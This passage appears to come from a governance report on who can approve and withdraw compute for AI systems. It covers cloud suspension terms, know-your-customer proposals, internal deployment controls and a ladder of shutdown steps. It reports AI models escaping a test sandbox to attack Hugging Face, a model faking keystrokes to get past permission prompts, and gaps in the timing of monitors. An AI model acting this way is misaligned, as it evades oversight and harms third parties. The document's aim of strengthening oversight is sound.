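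Both companies can withdraw compute as well. The insurer can shut down its machines whenever it likes. AWS may suspend all or part of the insurer's access, or one end user's, "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that any of these conditions applies:

- the use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to anyone else;
- the use could harm AWS's systems or another customer's;
- the use could expose AWS, its affiliates or anyone else to liability;
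- the use could be fraudulent;
- the customer or an end user is in material breach of the agreement;
- the customer has not paid;
- the customer is insolvent or has stopped operating normally.

AWS must notify the customer but does not have to wait before acting. Several conditions require only that something "could" happen, so AWS can act on a reasonable suspicion. The conditions do not mention AI, but they cover the obvious emergencies. For example, an AI agent that attacked another company from rented machines would clearly pose a security risk to a third party.

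A mistaken suspension would be expensive for the customer. AWS may bill for charges that accrue during the suspension, owes no service credits for that period, and excludes liability for lost profits and downtime. An insurer that lost its claims model for two days would probably bear the cost itself.

AWS can also end the contract. It must give 30 days' notice if it has no reason, but it can terminate immediately if the problem behind a suspension cannot be fixed or has lasted 30 days, or to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities". An official who wanted AWS to drop a customer therefore might not need a court order, if AWS were willing. After an ordinary termination, a customer that has paid its bills has 30 days to retrieve its data, but AWS does not promise this when it terminates for cause. A company that keeps the only copy of its fine-tuned weights in the same account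 could then lose the model as well as its computing power.

Other hosts promise more warning. Modal, a New York cloud company that runs AI workloads, agrees in its *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) to notify customers and let them fix the problem before suspending them, except in an emergency. Google, in a 2024 version of its support pages, also reserved the right to suspend a cloud project without warning in an emergency. Otherwise, it said it would email the project's owner at the address used to create the project, and might suspend the project if nobody responded in time. If that address belongs to an engineer who has since left the company, nobody may see the warnings. A shared address that somebody checks at weekends is better.

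The host can see only part of the customer's work. It has the billing and chip-usage records that Heim and colleagues describe, and it can watch for signs of abuse. Google Cloud lists leaked keys, cryptocurrency activity, malware and phishing among the problems it looks for. AWS agrees not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. Outside signs can still reveal problems that the customer has missed. Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected ROME's cryptocurrency mining when the developers' own measures of training progress had not. But a host would find it much harder to notice that a claims model had started rejecting valid claims, because its chip use and network traffic would look normal.

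### Managed model services and their sellers

With a managed model service, the customer approves only spending or tokens, and the host decides how many machines serve the requests. If the host raises the customer's rate limit, the customer may never learn whether the host added machines or gave it a larger share of machines that other customers also use.

The host of a managed service also runs the software that receives prompts, which customers run themselves on rented machines. The host is therefore technically able to record or filter the prompts. Whether its staff may read them depends on the contract and on how the host has built the service.

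A managed service may also have a seller separate from the host. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AI21 Labs and Anthropic sell their own models on Bedrock, while AWS sells the Qwen models that Alibaba trained.

| Models on Bedrock | Trained by | Sold by | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21's models | AI21 Labs | AI21 Labs | AWS, and AI21 to the extent its licence allows |
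| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS or Anthropic |
| Qwen | Alibaba | AWS | AWS |

An insurer that uses Claude on Bedrock has therefore accepted terms from two companies, and either can suspend its access. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk or under attack, or that the customer or its users are breaking the law or Anthropic's usage rules. It may also do so if providing the service would be illegal or become materially more expensive. Anthropic promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, and does not promise to give it in advance.

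If Anthropic suspended the insurer's access because of something an employee had typed, the insurer would have to resolve it with Anthropic, even if it had a good relationship with AWS. If the problem was an unpaid AWS bill, Anthropic probably could not help. The insurer needs an emergency contact at each company and should know which problems each one handles.

A dispute between AWS and Anthropic could also stop the insurer's claims model, even if the insurer had done nothing wrong. Anthropic may suspend customers if a supplier stops providing something Anthropic needs to serve them, and AWS may end a customer's contract immediately if its relationship with a technology partner ends. Anthropic excludes liability for the resulting losses.

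Qwen is simpler in this respect. AWS is both host and seller, and Alibaba cannot switch off AWS's copies because it has published the weights. The customer still has to accept the licence for each Qwen model. The drawback is that the customer has no sales contract with Alibaba, which trained the model and knows most about its faults.

Moving an application from Claude to Qwen removes Anthropic's power to stop the application, even though the software change can be small and the same AWS account works for both models. Whoever approves the compute should therefore also approve the choice of model, and record the seller as well as the host.

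Anthropic's terms also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and use of the service. Some researchers want the law to require companies that rent out machines to make similar checks on their customers.

### The case for making hosts gatekeepers

If a government regulates large AI models but relies on developers to report what they are training, it may not learn about a violation until too late. Large models need thousands of chips, which many developers rent from a fairly small number of hosts. Those hosts can see who is using compute on that scale, even if the developers don't report it.

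Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that governments use hosts as they use banks. A bank has to verify who its customers are and watch for suspicious ones. Under the proposal, a host would do the same for customers who use more than a set amount of compute. It would keep records, report customers who matched the government's description of high risk, and deny access to those the government wanted to exclude.

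Egan and Heim contrast control over cloud access with export controls on chips. An exporter cannot recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country, whereas a host can reduce or end cloud access at any time. Hosts also already have most of the data they would need to calculate how much computing a customer has used. They bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations by estimating how hard the chips worked. For example, 1,000 H100s that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 30 days perform about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

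In 2024, Heim and colleagues expanded the idea into four roles:

| Role | What the host would do |
|---|---|
| Security | Protect models, weights and data against theft and attack |
| Record keeping | Keep basic records of who used how much compute |
| Verification | Check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run exceeded a threshold |
| Enforcement | Restrict or refuse compute to customers who break the rules |

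Heim and colleagues point out that other industries already work like this. Airlines, for example, must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. A host might similarly refuse to run a model that lacked a required licence, or disable one that was spreading from machine to machine like a computer worm. Enforcement goes furthest of the four roles, and they propose it only for "some cases". California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed parts of this scheme on the operators of large clusters.

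The proposals are mainly meant to find the few customers who are training very large models. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, although they add that the same roles could help regulate those too. Egan and Heim leave out compute used for large-scale inference. Neither proposal was written with the insurer in mind, whether it uses Claude on Bedrock or runs a downloaded model on 16 rented GPUs.

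### Objections to gatekeeping

A host loses revenue when it turns a customer away, about $96,000 a day for a customer using 1,000 GPUs at an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour. The temptation to approve is greatest with the largest AI developers, which bring in the most revenue and which a gatekeeper would most need to watch. A host may also compete with its customer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, and might then be too quick to find a violation. Heavy fines could make hosts less lenient, but they would also give a host a respectable reason to cut off a rival. A gatekeeper law would therefore need to let customers appeal quickly to somebody other than the host.

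Heim and colleagues acknowledge worries about competition but expect a limited effect, since their measures would cover only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That threshold would spare small companies the paperwork, but it does not address the conflict of interest, which is worst among the large companies still covered.

Customers also rent machines expecting the host not to look at their work, and a hospital or bank might leave a host that did. Heim and colleagues answer that the records hosts already hold are not confidential and reveal enough. This is convincing for how much compute a customer used, but not for what it was used for. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove more, such as what data they used to train a model or whether they ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Until then, a host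 can confirm that a job used 10^24 operations but not that those operations went to the approved project.

A host may not even know how much computing power a customer is using if the customer has several hosts. A developer that spread 1.2 × 10^26 operations evenly over four cloud companies would exceed California's threshold, but each host would see only 3 × 10^25. A series of separate experiments is fairly easy to split this way, but a single training run is harder because the machines have to exchange data constantly. Egan and Heim recommend that hosts cooperate to prevent evasion, and that the government explain how they can share information without breaking competition law. A customer might also move to a host in a country with looser rules, so both papers recommend that other governments adopt similar schemes.

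Egan and Heim mention that identity checks could also stop an AI agent from acquiring compute on its own. If every customer has to be a real person or company, an agent should be unable to open an account. But the check doesn't stop an agent from using somebody else's account. The agent that ran up the DN42 bill had its operator's key, so even a perfect identity check would have found a genuine customer.

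A more basic objection is that responsibility should follow control, and the customer controls what the model is for. This is partly right, but the host controls the machines. AWS's agreement divides the duties in its own favour. A customer who learns that an end user is breaking the rules must suspend that user immediately, while AWS may suspend the customer but never promises to, even if the workload is dangerous.

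It makes sense to give each company duties that match what it can see and do. A host can keep customers' work separate, record who rented which machines, and stop a machine quickly when the customer asks or the law requires it. It is reasonable to make these duties compulsory. But a host is badly placed to judge whether a customer's use of a model is worthwhile or safe, and a law that made it approve each use would probably lead to either automatic approvals or intrusive inspections.

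### Customer identification in the United States

The US Commerce Department proposed part of this scheme in January 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the rule would have given cloud companies two main duties: to verify the identity of foreign customers through a "Customer Identification Program", and to report transactions with foreign persons that could result in the training of certain large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud infrastructure.

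The proposal applied far more clearly to companies that rent out machines than to those that sell access to models. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a definition limited to services on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". A customer who rents a GPU can run such software, but one who only sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock probably can't.

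The rule does not appear to have become final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists it as proposed and not enacted. Its legal basis has also weakened. The rule rested on two executive orders: President Trump's from January 2021, on verifying foreign customers' identity, and President Biden's from October 2023, which added AI training and foreign resellers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The older order could still support identity checks, but the AI reporting would need another legal basis.

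A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) introduced it to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on American chips. Until then, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls did not bar a data centre from giving customers remote access, even if shipping the chips to those customers' countries required a licence.

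Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' speed. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. A change of use can also require a licence, so a host cannot avoid this requirement by buying chips for one purpose and later renting them out for another. Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

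This comes closer to government authorisation of compute than the AI laws do, because it requires official permission above a stated amount of compute. It applies whether the customer trains a model or only runs one. But the permission depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on what the model does.

Under the rule, a company that rents out 1,000 H100s will also need to know who ultimately owns its customer, and Morrison Foerster advise data-centre operators to review their customer checks. They also explain that the threshold applies to linked data centres together, so a host cannot stay below it by splitting a customer's work between two buildings that it runs as one system. A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s from each of two unrelated hosts might still stay below the threshold at both, if neither host had other such customers.

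### OpenAI's models and the open sandbox at Modal

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also used computing power that its makers did not own. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could attack computer systems, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test answers.

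The agent in the Hugging Face incident used a sandbox in a Modal customer's account. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had deployed an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Modal said that neither its platform nor the isolation between customers was breached and that no other customer's work was affected. Hugging Face, quoted by Claims Journal, said the agent used the sandbox as a base for the whole campaign.

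Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, gives the dates, partly from Reuters:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 | The models begin trying to escape the test environment |
| 11 to 13 | The agent is active in Hugging Face's systems |
| Weekend of 18 | OpenAI's staff find evidence in their logs |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, which has already reported the attack to the FBI |
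| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI had the duty to authorise the test, and somebody there had presumably approved the models, the machines and the purpose. OpenAI says the models then used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to try to get access to the internet. Like ROME, they used approved machines for an unapproved purpose. An alert for tests that use far more compute than expected might have caught this, though OpenAI has not published figures showing how far the use exceeded what was expected.

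OpenAI could not have authorised the use of Modal's or Hugging Face's machines. A developer running such a test should therefore specify which systems the models may reach, as well as how much compute they may use, and put somebody on duty who can stop the test without asking permission. OpenAI took about nine days to connect the attack with its own test, and by then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the agent's activity on its machines. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

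Modal's customer was responsible for deciding who could use the compute in its account. By leaving the application open, it in effect gave everyone on the internet standing approval, with no named user or agreed purpose. Modal's standard terms forbid customers to give third parties direct access to its service, but this customer may have had a different contract, and it is arguable whether using an application counts as direct access. Some applications, such as a website that teaches programming, need to run strangers' code. Their owners should still set a small limit on total use and restrict which outside addresses the code can contact. Modal recommends restricting the addresses and requiring a login.

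The customer's identity is not public. Claims Journal reports that Axios linked the sandbox to CyberGym, an earlier test of hacking ability from the same research group as the test OpenAI was running. One of the researchers said he did not know who had set up the sandbox. If it was a forgotten experiment, an end date on the original approval might have closed it before the agent arrived.

Modal's own duty was to keep its customers separate, provide safe default settings and be able to stop a sandbox quickly. It says open access is never the default. Modal has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also reported no evidence of wider harm to the services whose accounts its models had used, though it did not name Modal among them. It would be unreasonable to expect Modal to approve every program its customers run, but it could reasonably warn a customer whose application lets unidentified people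 run code. Its terms also allow it to suspend the application immediately in an emergency, though it can only do this if it notices the emergency or somebody reports it.

Verifying its customer's identity would have done little to help Modal prevent this, because the sandbox would still have been open. Good records would have helped more, since investigators needed to work out whose agent was responsible. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, advises companies to check whether their own staff have left any sandboxes open on outside machines. It also advises them to ask hosts whether the contract requires the host to report an incident that starts elsewhere on a shared platform and reaches the customer.

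## When a developer or deployer runs the model on its own machines

When an organisation owns its machines, no outside host can refuse a request, suspend an account or send a bill. If a bank's head of data science wants to use 16 GPUs already in the bank's basement, only someone else at the bank can refuse. The people who request the compute, approve it and later check how it was used all work for the bank, and may all report to the same director. The bank has to assign approval and checking to different people itself, because no hosting contract will require it.

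A developer that rents its machines can be in nearly the same position as one that owns them. A cloud company could in principle cut off OpenAI or Anthropic, but it probably can't tell whether its chips are running a model the public uses or one known only to the developer.

### Unreleased models at work inside the developer

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before public release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and that it did not plan to release. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic trained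 the model, runs it and benefits from the faster work. An approval procedure that begins when a company prepares a public release would not cover a model like this one.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, say a developer has lost control of an internal deployment when people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes that AI makes to its code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or society. This definition doesn't require the model to have a hostile aim, or any aim of its own. An agent that starts 500 machines to finish a job by morning might fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act's examples of loss of control, but it would meet this definition if nobody could have noticed the machines and stopped them before serious harm followed.

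The time limit in the definition is hard to meet. Carlucci and colleagues collected what developers have published about monitoring their own agents. OpenAI reported that an AI monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes before review. But both OpenAI and Anthropic describe reviews that take place after the agent's session has ended, so if an agent works all day, its first actions go unreviewed for the whole day. Some developers also block risky actions as they happen. A quota is a simple way to do this for compute. A limit of ten machines, for example, blocks an agent's request for an eleventh during the session, before any review takes place.

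Giving internal agents more compute can produce more flagged activity than human reviewers can read. Anthropic reported that its reviewers read roughly 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. If a manager approved ten times as much compute for internal agents and flagged cases grew in proportion, the same reviewers would receive about 300 summaries a week and still read about 30. Whoever approves the increase should also request more reviewers, or accept in writing that people will check only about a tenth of the flagged cases.

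Monitoring can also miss agents altogether. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, lists a section on "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". A developer that approves compute by project may not notice such agents, because they can run on GPUs the project already has.

### Who may approve internal use

To find out who holds each power, Carlucci and colleagues described one typical developer by combining the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with related reports and laws. In that description, an executive-level safety officer may allow staff to use a model temporarily before a full audit is complete. The developer also has some ability to pause or restrict a model, or to fall back on a weaker one it trusts more. But the documents don't identify who may do this, or who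 maintains the rules on which sensitive resources a model may reach.

Carlucci and colleagues present this as a finding about public documents, since the developers may have assigned these jobs without publishing it. The imbalance is also a little smaller than they suggest, because under their own table the safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding whether to scale up. But the power to act once a model is in use and something looks wrong remains unassigned, and that is when somebody would most need to take away its compute.

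Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is more specific about deployment. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. But the policy does not name anyone who must approve the use of compute. Its closest provision requires the officer to ensure that enough resources go into carrying out the policy. This sets a minimum for safety work but does not limit the resources used for other work.

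Approval to use a model may not cover how much computing power it gets. Suppose the two executives allow 50 engineers to use a new model as a coding assistant, and a research team later has 10,000 copies of it run experiments without supervision. The second use could do far more damage, even though the model is the same. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company's risk reports to cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Including a GPU limit in the original approval would reveal the change earlier, because the research team would have to request more.

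The same officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports that somebody has broken it. Without other checks, the officer could end up judging a complaint about their own decision. To guard against this, Anthropic lets staff report instead to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and requires complaints about the officer to go to a board member as well. The board receives a summary of complaints every quarter, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

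These measures work best for misconduct that a colleague can see. An engineer may overhear that a manager skipped a safety test, but is unlikely to know that a team has 4,000 GPUs when it was approved for only 3,000. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees. If the logs record compute, somebody could find the extra 1,000 GPUs by comparing them with the approvals.

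The public usually finds out later. Anthropic, for example, has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Staff may be using the model during that time.

### Separating the approver from the checker

Developers already have a procedure for preventing theft of model weights that would also suit large internal computing jobs. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, make that access temporary, and demand a justification each time. Its security team would also review changes to infrastructure. Under a similar rule for compute, an engineer who wanted 5,000 GPUs would give a purpose and an end date, and a colleague outside the project would have to agree before the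 scheduler released the machines. A developer has to extend the rule to cover compute, because an engineer can start 5,000 GPUs without asking for a copy of the weights.

Checking how computing power was used is a separate job from approving it, and relies on evidence of what actually ran rather than a forecast. Suppose a research director approves 2,000 GPUs for two weeks of safety tests, and the team runs tests on 1,500 of them and a training experiment on the other 500. The total matches the approval, so only someone who compares the jobs with the stated purpose would find the difference, as with ROME's cryptocurrency mining. The checker should read the scheduler's own records, because the team would probably report that all 2,000 GPUs ran safety tests. The checker also needs to report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the experiment.

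A company with ten employees can't set up a separate department to check approvals, but it can ask whoever does the accounts to read a monthly list of computing jobs, with the approver's name beside each, and query any without a name.

AI agents create a further problem because they may be able to give the approval themselves. Carlucci and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic documented during its work on Mythos Preview, in which the model got past permission prompts by scripting simulated keystrokes. A "yes" to a "Start 40 more GPUs?" dialogue box on the agent's own machine is therefore weak evidence that a person approved. The approver should answer from another machine, with a credential that the agent can't use. For training and evaluation, it is simpler to run the agent's actions in sandboxes that have no general access to the company's machines, as the typical developer does in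 Carlucci and colleagues' description.

Controls also loosen over time through changes that each seem sensible. For example, a manager might raise a quota for a deadline and forget to lower it, or an engineer might delete an alert that has never caught anything. Carlucci and colleagues expect such changes to keep loosening controls, because staff are under pressure to work faster and come to trust a model that has caused no trouble. They suggest tracking how many exceptions are open and how old they are, which a checker could do in an hour a month. They also point out that a new model can immediately make existing controls inadequate. An approval of 200 GPUs for one model should therefore lapse when a stronger model replaces it, even if the number of GPUs stays the same.

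This account of how such a company could go wrong is based on reasoning, without access to any developer's operational records, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But quotas that outlive their purpose are common enough in ordinary IT departments that a developer should expect to have some.

### Outside reviewers

A developer can invite outsiders to check its internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot run by METR, a research group that evaluates AI risks, between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which concerned agents used inside the four companies and the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning roughly that agents run outside the company's control.

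METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on what the developer lets the reviewers see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but redacted nothing. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the safeguards work. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

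According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026), Anthropic then gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that the report contained redactions. This is a reasonable compromise if Anthropic's reason is genuine, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

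METR can publish a warning but can't lower a quota. A reviewer who comes a few times a year is also unlikely to notice an unapproved job that runs for one night. Outside review is more useful for testing whether the company's own checkers would have noticed such a job. The monthly compute reports that California's SB 27 would require could help outsiders know where to look.

### Copies that the developer cannot recall

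A developer cannot stop a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, because neither the weights nor the software that runs them needs a connection to the developer. A bank could download Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, disconnect the server from the internet and run the model for years. Meta could take down its download page or sue over a breach of the licence, but someone at the bank would still have to shut the model down.

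The power to withdraw the model passes to whoever runs each copy, as reflected in the limit on shutdown in California's vetoed SB 1047. Some work that a developer or host would otherwise do passes to them too. If a bank ran its own copy of a Meta model and Meta discovered a serious flaw, Meta could announce it, but somebody at the bank would have to read the announcement and decide whether to act. The bank could go on using the faulty model simply because the engineer who installed it had left. If it used Claude through a cloud service instead, it might lose the model without being asked.

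The bank may also have more copies than it knows about. An engineer who sets up Llama on a server might keep the model file on a laptop and in a backup, and a colleague might copy it to a second server for testing. If the bank orders the model shut down, stopping the first server leaves the second one running. The order has to cover every machine with a copy, so somebody needs a list of those machines.

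### What a purchasing threshold misses

Many organisations rely on purchasing rules to control computing. The rules work when a model needs a new machine, but a great many models fit on machines that the organisation already has. The memory that the weights need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

- at two bytes each, 70 billion × 2 = 140 GB;
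- at half a byte each, 70 billion × 0.5 = 35 GB.

Storing a parameter in half a byte allows only 16 possible values, so the model loses some accuracy but often remains good enough for everyday work.

The model also needs working memory, mostly for the cache that grows with the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight pairs of 128-number lists for every token. At two bytes per number, that makes 80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, per token. A prompt of 8,000 tokens needs about 2.6 GB, and one of the maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, needs about 43 GB.

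| Bytes per parameter | Weights | With an 8,000-token prompt | With the longest prompt | H100s needed (80 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 GB | 143 GB | 183 GB | 2, or 3 for the longest prompt |
| 1 | 70 GB | 73 GB | 113 GB | 1, or 2 for the longest prompt |
| 0.5 | 35 GB | 38 GB | 78 GB | 1, with almost nothing to spare for the longest prompt |

The table counts one user at a time. Ten users with 8,000-token prompts would need about 26 GB of cache between them.

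Suppose the bank's finance director must approve any equipment that costs more than $25,000. Two years ago the director approved a server with eight H100s for detecting fraud, and two of the GPUs are now usually idle. An engineer downloads the 70-billion-parameter model for free and runs it on those two. At an illustrative price of $4 per GPU-hour, renting two H100s for a year would cost 2 × $4 × 8,760 = $70,080, nearly three times the threshold. But nobody asks the director, because the bank has bought nothing. At 700 watts each, the GPUs would use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours in the year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly $1,800 of electricity, which would be hard to notice in the building's bill.

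At half a byte per parameter, the engineer could even use a workstation or laptop with 64 GB of memory available to its graphics chip. Such a machine costs a few thousand dollars, so even a new one would fall below the threshold.

Idle GPUs cost the bank almost nothing, so there is little to approve until the fraud team needs all eight on a busy day before Christmas and finds only six free. By then, the engineer's model may also be answering questions from 200 colleagues who don't know that it depends on spare machines.

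A rule based on use would cover cases that the purchasing rule misses. The bank could require approval when anyone reserves a GPU on a shared server for more than a day, when a model starts answering other people's requests, or when it gains the ability to act through tools. An engineer who tests a small model alone on a laptop would need no permission. The bank would need a scheduler to enforce the first condition, because on a server without one, anybody who can log in can usually take all eight GPUs.

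### Strangers on a model server

On 12 June 2026, a stranger's hacking program began sending prompts to a model server that required no password. Clark (2026) describes the case in *LLMjacking evolved*, written for the security company Sysdig. The server ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama receives requests on network port 11434 and by default doesn't check who sent them. If the owner connects such a server to the public internet, anyone who finds it can use its compute.

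The program attacked computer systems in stages and had the model make the decisions at each stage. The model identified the target's software, matched it to known flaws, wrote an attack and searched captured files for passwords. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. Two days later, the program used the model for another six and a half hours over three sessions. Every target was a private practice system, and Clark allows that the tool itself might have had a legitimate purpose, but the stranger was still taking somebody else's computing power.

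If the program kept one GPU busy for all 15 hours, the stolen compute would have been worth only $60 at $4 an hour. In 2024 Sysdig estimated that thieves with a stolen cloud account could cost its owner up to $46,000 a day, but that owner would receive a bill. Someone who owns the server gets no invoice for compute, and the server has no quota unless somebody sets one. There was also no outside host to notice the traffic.

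Clark doesn't name the server's owner. Sysdig could read everything the program sent, so the server may have been a decoy for attackers. If it was, the case is good evidence that strangers find and use open servers, but it can't show how long a real owner would take to notice. Open servers are easy to find. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries, though some probably belong to hobbyists.

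An inventory of model servers could have revealed the problem before the stranger did. Clark advises organisations to scan their own internet addresses for an open port 11434, as an attacker would. The scan is quick but misses servers that use another port or program, so organisations should also look for unlisted machines with busy GPUs. The inventory should record each server's owner, purpose, models and who should have access, and any server without an owner is a good candidate for switching off.

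Access control would have stopped the program at its first request. Ollama has no built-in login, so the owner has to put one in front of it or set the server to accept requests only from the same machine or the internal network. A login also links each request to a name, which is necessary to tell approved use from theft. It doesn't stop a thief who has valid credentials, as in the case of the agency whose AWS keys were stolen.

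If a login fails to keep intruders out, the owner can still detect them by checking for unexplained load. Clark says that an owner in this position would see more computing than usual and an open port, but no sign of the attack itself. The timing could have helped here, because the first session ran from 15:43 UTC on a Friday (16:43 in London in summer) until after one in the morning, and the program returned on the Sunday. On a server that office staff use, busy GPUs at those hours should lead somebody to check the log. There they would have found requests from an internet address in Hyderabad, some of them for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that an Ollama server doesn't have.

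On a server that runs day and night, an extra load of this size could easily go unnoticed. The owner would do better to compare the number of requests the server answered with the number the approved applications sent. If the claims software at an insurance company sent 4,000 requests on Friday and the server answered 4,600, somebody else sent the other 600.

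## Withdrawing compute, from user access to the power supply

An engineer who finds 600 unexplained requests on a model server could block one user, cut off the electricity to the whole building, or take one of several steps in between. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that developers prepare such steps in advance, an idea borrowed from teams that respond to computer break-ins. Their "deployment corrections" fall into five groups: restricting users, limiting how often users can call the model, removing capabilities, forbidding particular uses, and shutting the model down. "Powering off", one of the shutdown options, means disconnecting the part of the data centre where the model runs.

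O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers that control access to their models, and excluded open-weight models. But any host can apply the same principle of using the narrowest step that will work and having harsher ones ready.

### From one user to the whole site

| Step | Who normally holds the control | How quickly it acts | What else stops | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict users | Administrator of the account or service | Seconds to minutes | Anything else that uses the same account or key | Very little |
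| 2. Slow or stop inference | Whoever runs the model service | Seconds to minutes | Every application that uses the service | Unfinished answers |
| 3. Cut the quota | Cloud company, or the administrator of the account or scheduler | Minutes, for new machines only | Other projects' requests for machines | None |
| 4. Stop the machines | Tenant or owner | Minutes | Everything else on those machines | Memory and temporary disks |
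| 5. Isolate the machines | Tenant, host or network administrator | Seconds to minutes | Anything that relies on their connections | Logs they were sending elsewhere |
| 6. Switch them off remotely | Owner of the hardware | Seconds | Everything else on those machines | Memory and the latest writes to disk |
| 7. Cut rack power | Data-centre operator, sometimes the tenant | Seconds remotely, longer by hand | Every machine in the rack | The same, for the whole rack |
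| 8. Cut site power | Data-centre operator | Seconds with an emergency switch; perhaps days if generators take over | Every customer on the site | The same, for the whole site |

These are typical times, and they assume that somebody with the right permission is already at a keyboard.

Blocking a user may not take effect at once. Cloud accounts often issue temporary credentials that stay valid for hours, so an administrator who deletes a stolen key should also block any credentials that the thief obtained with it.

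Stopping inference may leave an AI agent's program running. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that the model only produces a request, such as one to send an email, and ordinary software with access to the email account carries it out. That software may still carry out instructions it received before the model stopped, or send its next question to a different model. Someone must also stop the program or revoke its credentials. No step in the table reverses a completed payment, so Perez suggests a compulsory delay before some irreversible actions.

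Cutting the quota prevents replacement machines from starting but doesn't stop those already running, so it comes before stopping them. If an insurance company's scaling rule keeps at least four machines running and an engineer stops all four, the software will start four more within minutes. Before stopping the old machines, the engineer has to set the rule's minimum and maximum to zero or block new machines in the account.

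Isolation means cutting a machine's network connections while leaving it on. It suits machines that can't be stopped normally or that investigators want to examine. On some cloud networks, existing connections can stay open after the network rules change, so the engineer should check that traffic has stopped.

The steps run from the least disruptive to the most, but an emergency can justify a different order. For example, isolation should probably come first if an agent is attacking another company. If a model is giving customers wrong answers, stopping inference is enough, and the power can stay on.

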